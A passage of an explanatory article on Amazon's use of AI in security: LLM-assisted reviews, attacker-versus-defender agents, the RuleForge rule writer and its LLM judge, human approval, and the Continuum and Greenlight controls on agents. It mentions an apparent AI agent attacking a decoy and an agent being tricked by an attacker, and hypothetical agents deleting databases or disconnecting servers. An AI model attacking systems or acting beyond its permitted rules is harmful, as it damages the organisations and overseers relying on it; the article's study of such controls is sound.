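Amazon may have had good reasons to wait, such as watching the attackers or warning victims privately. But it declined to tell CyberScoop why it was sharing the information months later, so its reasons can't be weighed against the drawbacks of waiting. Amazon can publish faster, since Poireault reported that its account of PHP2Shell was public about a day after the fixes. It is unclear from the Cisco account whether GuardDuty's customers received any of the details before November.

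## Whether AI lets a security team act fast enough

A warning is useful only if a security team can act on it before the attacker finishes, and the apparent AI agent in Amazon's decoy finished in under 13 minutes. Schmidt says AI has sped up reviewing new software, investigating incidents, searching attack data and writing new detections. Reviews and most detection work happen before an attack, but a team would have to investigate and decide whether to block the intruder within those 13 minutes.

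### Security reviews before launch

Every new service or feature at AWS has to pass a security review before launch. Engineers read the code, assess the design and work out how someone might attack it. Schmidt told Runtime that his teams review thousands of applications a month and that a review could once add months to a project. Amazon trained language models on its past reviews, including the changes that fixed each flaw. The models now flag similar flaws in new software for a person to check.

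In February 2025, Schmidt said in AWS's *Right-Sizing Security Across Amazon Businesses* that this work was "still in the science stage." He forecast that AI would eventually cut the human workload in application security by 60 to 70 percent. About four months later, he told Runtime that AI had significantly accelerated reviews, but he didn't say by how much.

He also gave no figures for missed flaws or false alarms, and no comparison with unaided reviewers. A fair test would give the same 100 applications, with known flaws, to junior engineers with the model, junior engineers without it, and senior engineers without it. Amazon may have run a similar test internally.

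Missed flaws are a particular concern because Amazon trained the models on past reviews, which contain only the flaws that reviewers noticed. If every reviewer overlooked some kind of flaw, code with that flaw would appear safe in the training data.

### Investigating incidents and questioning the data

Investigators spend much of their time matching records from different systems. A login in one log, a new user account in a second and a large download in a third may all belong to the same attack. Schmidt told Runtime that AI now does hours of this work in minutes. One of his colleagues told ITPro that AI had "dramatically reduced" the time from a first signal to plausible courses of action. Neither said how often the AI matched the wrong records, which could lead a team to shut down one stolen account while the intruder carries on with another.

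AI also lets engineers search attack data in plain language. Schmidt gave CyberScoop the example of asking for every attempt to break into a particular version of a particular database from VPN addresses that a known attacker normally uses. Software has to turn that request into a search with three conditions: the event was a break-in attempt, the target ran that version of the database, and the source address is one the attacker normally uses. Suppose the records hold 10,000 attempts against the database, 400 of them involve that version, and 12 of those come from the attacker's usual addresses. The engineer then has 12 records to read instead of 10,000.

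An analyst who knows the data well could write the same search by hand, so Schmidt overstates the case when he says, "You can't do that otherwise." The gain from AI is that many more people can ask such questions, and ask a follow-up without waiting for a specialist.

The search can be wrong in ways that don't show in the answer. A careless match for version 14.1 would also return version 14.10. Some of the 12 visitors may be innocent users of the same VPNs. An empty result could mean nobody attacked or the software built the search badly. The tool most helps engineers who can't read the search itself, and they can't tell which of these happened.

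### Agents that produce new detections

Amazon also has AI agents play attacker and defender against each other. In SiliconANGLE's *The cybersecurity workforce is shifting* (2025), Schmidt said the defending agents extract signatures, the recognizable traces of an attack, in minutes instead of days, weeks or months.

Amazon Science's *How Amazon uses AI agents to anticipate and counter cyber threats* puts the whole process at about four hours, down from weeks, which is still longer than Schmidt's figure. Schmidt may have meant only writing the signature. The system, Autonomous Threat Analysis, grew out of an internal hackathon in August 2024. Attacking agents run real commands on test machines that have no connection to customers' data. Defending agents search the resulting logs to see whether existing rules caught the attack, and write a better rule if not. The logs also guard against invented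 results, because an attack that really ran leaves a timestamped record.

In one exercise, the agents worked on reverse shells, in which a hijacked machine connects out to the attacker and waits for commands. They carried out 37 variations, then generated 64 variants to improve a detection rule for Python. When Amazon tested the new rule on those variants and on one hour of real audit data, the rule raised no false alarms and missed no attacks.

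That test is small. If false alarms arrive at random, a rule that averages three an hour, or 72 a day, still has a 5 percent chance of raising none in a given hour. Amazon's own agents also generated the attacks, so the perfect score is little evidence about techniques those agents never produced. Amazon has also said the system can test more than 200 hacking methods in 90 minutes, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but that figure measures effort rather than attacks caught.

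Amazon has published much more about errors in a related system, which writes rules to recognize attempts to exploit newly disclosed flaws. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model writes five candidate rules for each flaw and can revise each one up to five times. A second model checks the rules for faults. Amazon then tests some kinds of rule on records of real web traffic, and a rule passes only if more than 70 percent of the addresses it matches are already labeled malicious. An engineer reviews the remaining rules.

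In a trial on 50 flaws, adding the judge cut false positives by 67 percent without changing the number of correct rules. The judge is still far from reliable. Given one good rule and one bad rule, it scores the good one higher about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Its reasoning matched a human expert's for six of nine rules, which Garg and colleagues say is not distinguishable from chance. For the other three, it was overconfident and missed problems that the experts had found.

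RuleForge was 336 percent more productive than people writing rules by hand in the last four months of 2025. Amazon Science's *How Amazon uses agentic AI for vulnerability detection at global scale* describes this as producing rules "faster," but the figure seems to compare how many rules each produced, not how soon a rule was ready after a flaw became public. RuleForge collects new flaws once a week, so a flaw can wait up to seven days before work on it begins.

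Garg and colleagues withheld the actual number of rules to avoid revealing what Amazon can detect. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from working out how much the rules still don't cover. They also deliberately limited how many flaws RuleForge handled, because more would have overwhelmed the engineers who approve the rules, so human review limited how fast the system could work.

### When a person has to approve

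Schmidt wanted that human check in 2025. He told CyberScoop that before a system blocks anything, a skilled person has to confirm that it is the right thing to do at that moment. In AWS's *AI security strategies from Amazon and the CIA* (2025), he said that a model asked the same question 100 times will not give the same answer every time.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, so inconsistency is only part of the problem. In the SiliconANGLE interview, Schmidt gave a better reason for limiting agents when he said that their freedom should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. He would be careful with a customer's production website and let automation do much more in a "toy box" used for experiments.

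Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that an intruder is on a server, and that waiting for approval would allow $100,000 of damage. Shutting the server down at once saves $95,000 on average. If the server runs a website and a mistaken shutdown would cost $5 million, the 5 percent risk of error costs $250,000 on average, so the agent should wait. If it is a test server and a mistake would cost $100, the risk costs only $5 on average, so the agent should act at once.

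This also explains how Schmidt could insist on human approval in June 2025 and tell Runtime, at about the same time, that agents would "shortly" take some actions by themselves. People would still make the decision, but once for a whole class of cases, by defining in advance when an action was safe. Eighteen months later, according to Knight, people at Amazon still signed off on mitigations that could be intrusive.

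Fixed firewall rules can block traffic automatically, without a person approving each block. The decisions Schmidt leaves to people are case-by-case judgments, such as whether to disconnect a customer's server because its behavior looks wrong.

For those decisions, the approver's speed matters as much as the model's. After a three-minute AI investigation, the team can still interrupt a 13-minute attack if the approver answers in two minutes, but not if the approver takes 15. Schmidt gave no figure for how long approval takes at Amazon. Hurrying approvers is also risky, because people who approve every action one by one start to miss things, as the analyst Shashi Bellamkonda notes in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026).

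### Continuum: from advice to action

In June 2026, AWS introduced Continuum, a service that finds and fixes flaws in code and lets customers loosen human control gradually. It gathers known flaws, searches for more, and ranks them by whether an attacker could reach them and how much damage would follow. It tries to exploit each one in a sealed-off copy of the system. If the attack works, Continuum proposes a patch or a network change and tests the patch in the same way.

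The trial attack works well for ruling out false alarms, because a successful break-in shows that the flaw is real. It helps less with missed flaws, since a failed attack may mean only that the AI didn't find the right method.

Continuum starts in "learn mode," in which a person approves its recommendations. Customers can later switch to "enforce mode" and let it make more fixes automatically, for the kinds of flaw and levels of risk they choose. At re:Invent in December 2026, AWS expanded the service to cover live attacks, though it offers this part only to selected customers. It combines alerts into a single description of an attack and recommends a response. Here too, a person approves each action at first.

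The product descriptions give no error rates, which a customer would need to decide when to stop requiring approval. InfoQ (2026) reported a complaint from the developer Yan Cui that Continuum overlaps with an existing service, AWS Security Agent, and could leave customers unsure which to use.

### Greenlight and the limits of a proof

AWS's other answer is to restrict what an agent can do. Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview at re:Invent, relies on automated reasoning, the use of mathematical logic to prove that a system has a stated property. AWS chief executive Matt Garman made the case for it with a calculation that Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reported. An agent that makes an error in 0.1 percent of its steps has only about a 35 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. (The exact figure is nearer 37 percent, and it assumes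 that errors are independent.)

Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination that a company has not approved. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts detailed rules from the company's documents and records, and automated reasoning checks the rules for conflicts and unintended routes. Once staff approve the rules, a gateway outside the AI agent checks each action against them. The agent can't change the rules, even if an attacker tricks it into trying.

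Take a company with an AI agent that answers support questions and should never see the payroll file. The company has three access rules:

1. The finance team may read the payroll file.
2. The reporting tool may read the payroll file.
3. The support agent may use the reporting tool.

No single rule gives the agent access to the file, and the system refuses if a tester has the agent request it directly. But the second and third rules together let the agent reach it through the reporting tool. Automated reasoning software turns the rules into logical formulas, checks whether any permitted series of steps leads from the agent to the file, and finds this route. Once the company deletes the third rule, the software can prove that no route remains.

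Ordinary testing could not prove that, because each test tries only one case, and rules with just 20 yes-or-no conditions have more than a million. AWS has used the method for years in Zelkova, software that checks what its customers' access rules allow. In the December interview with Knight, Schmidt said the question of whether data is accessible seems simple but is very hard to answer with certainty in complex distributed systems.

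However, the proof covers only the payroll file. If someone in finance copies the salaries into a shared spreadsheet, the agent can read them there, and the proof is still correct. Frank Dickson, an analyst whom CBINEWS quoted, said that math can show a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. The proof also assumes that connected tools report accurately, so it would not reveal that an identity check had wrongly listed someone as verified.

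A proof also doesn't show that a permitted action is wise. If the rules let a security agent disconnect any test server, it could disconnect the one that engineers are using to study a break-in. That would be a mistake, but it wouldn't break a rule. Greenlight would stop only those of Garman's errors that break a rule.

Greenlight can therefore limit the damage from a bad decision without making good decisions more likely, which could still save time. If a company can prove that its agent has no way to shut down the production website, the agent can't make the $5 million mistake and can act alone where an error costs $100. This advantage depends on fixed rules, and Moses has suggested that specialized AI agents might one day replace some of them, which would bring back the uncertainty that the proofs remove.

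### An identity for every agent

A company also needs to know which agents it has and who is using them. *Amazon's Steve Schmidt on why your AI agents are your biggest security* (2026), an unofficial summary of Schmidt's TechCrunch conversation, reports that he advises companies to list every agent, isolate each one from other systems and give it a unique identity tied to the person it works for.

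Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fetch a customer's file. If all agents share one account with broad access, the engineer may receive a file she isn't allowed to open, and the log will show only that "the agent" read it. If the agent has its own identity and also passes along the engineer's, the system can check both sets of permissions and record both names. Schmidt said at the June 2025 summit that companies must be able to prove to regulators what their agents did.

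Giving each agent its own identity also helps a team act quickly, because the team can cut off one hijacked agent and leave the rest running. Logs are less help in the moment, because if an agent deletes a database in ten seconds, they may record the deletion perfectly but won't prevent it.

### Whether security staff keep their jobs

Schmidt doesn't expect AI to replace security staff. He told CyberScoop that talk of it replacing junior engineers was "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). At the summit, he said that the industry can't hire enough skilled people and that staff are happier when AI takes over the "grunt work."

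His forecast of 60 to 70 percent less human work per review is consistent with this if Amazon has enough extra work to keep the same engineers busy, since they could do 2.5 to 3.3 times as many reviews. Schmidt said in February 2025 that it did, because engineers would examine services in more depth and cover applications that nobody had reviewed before. The shortage of reviewers for RuleForge supports his claim.

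The need for human approval is a weaker reason for confidence, because Continuum gives customers the option of dropping it one category at a time. Engineers' work is also changing. Schmidt said in December 2026 that they were moving from individual cases to directing fleets of agents (Mercer, 2026, *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls*). He wanted them to challenge the AI's conclusions and ask how to prove them. A junior engineer who has never done the analysis by hand may find that difficult.
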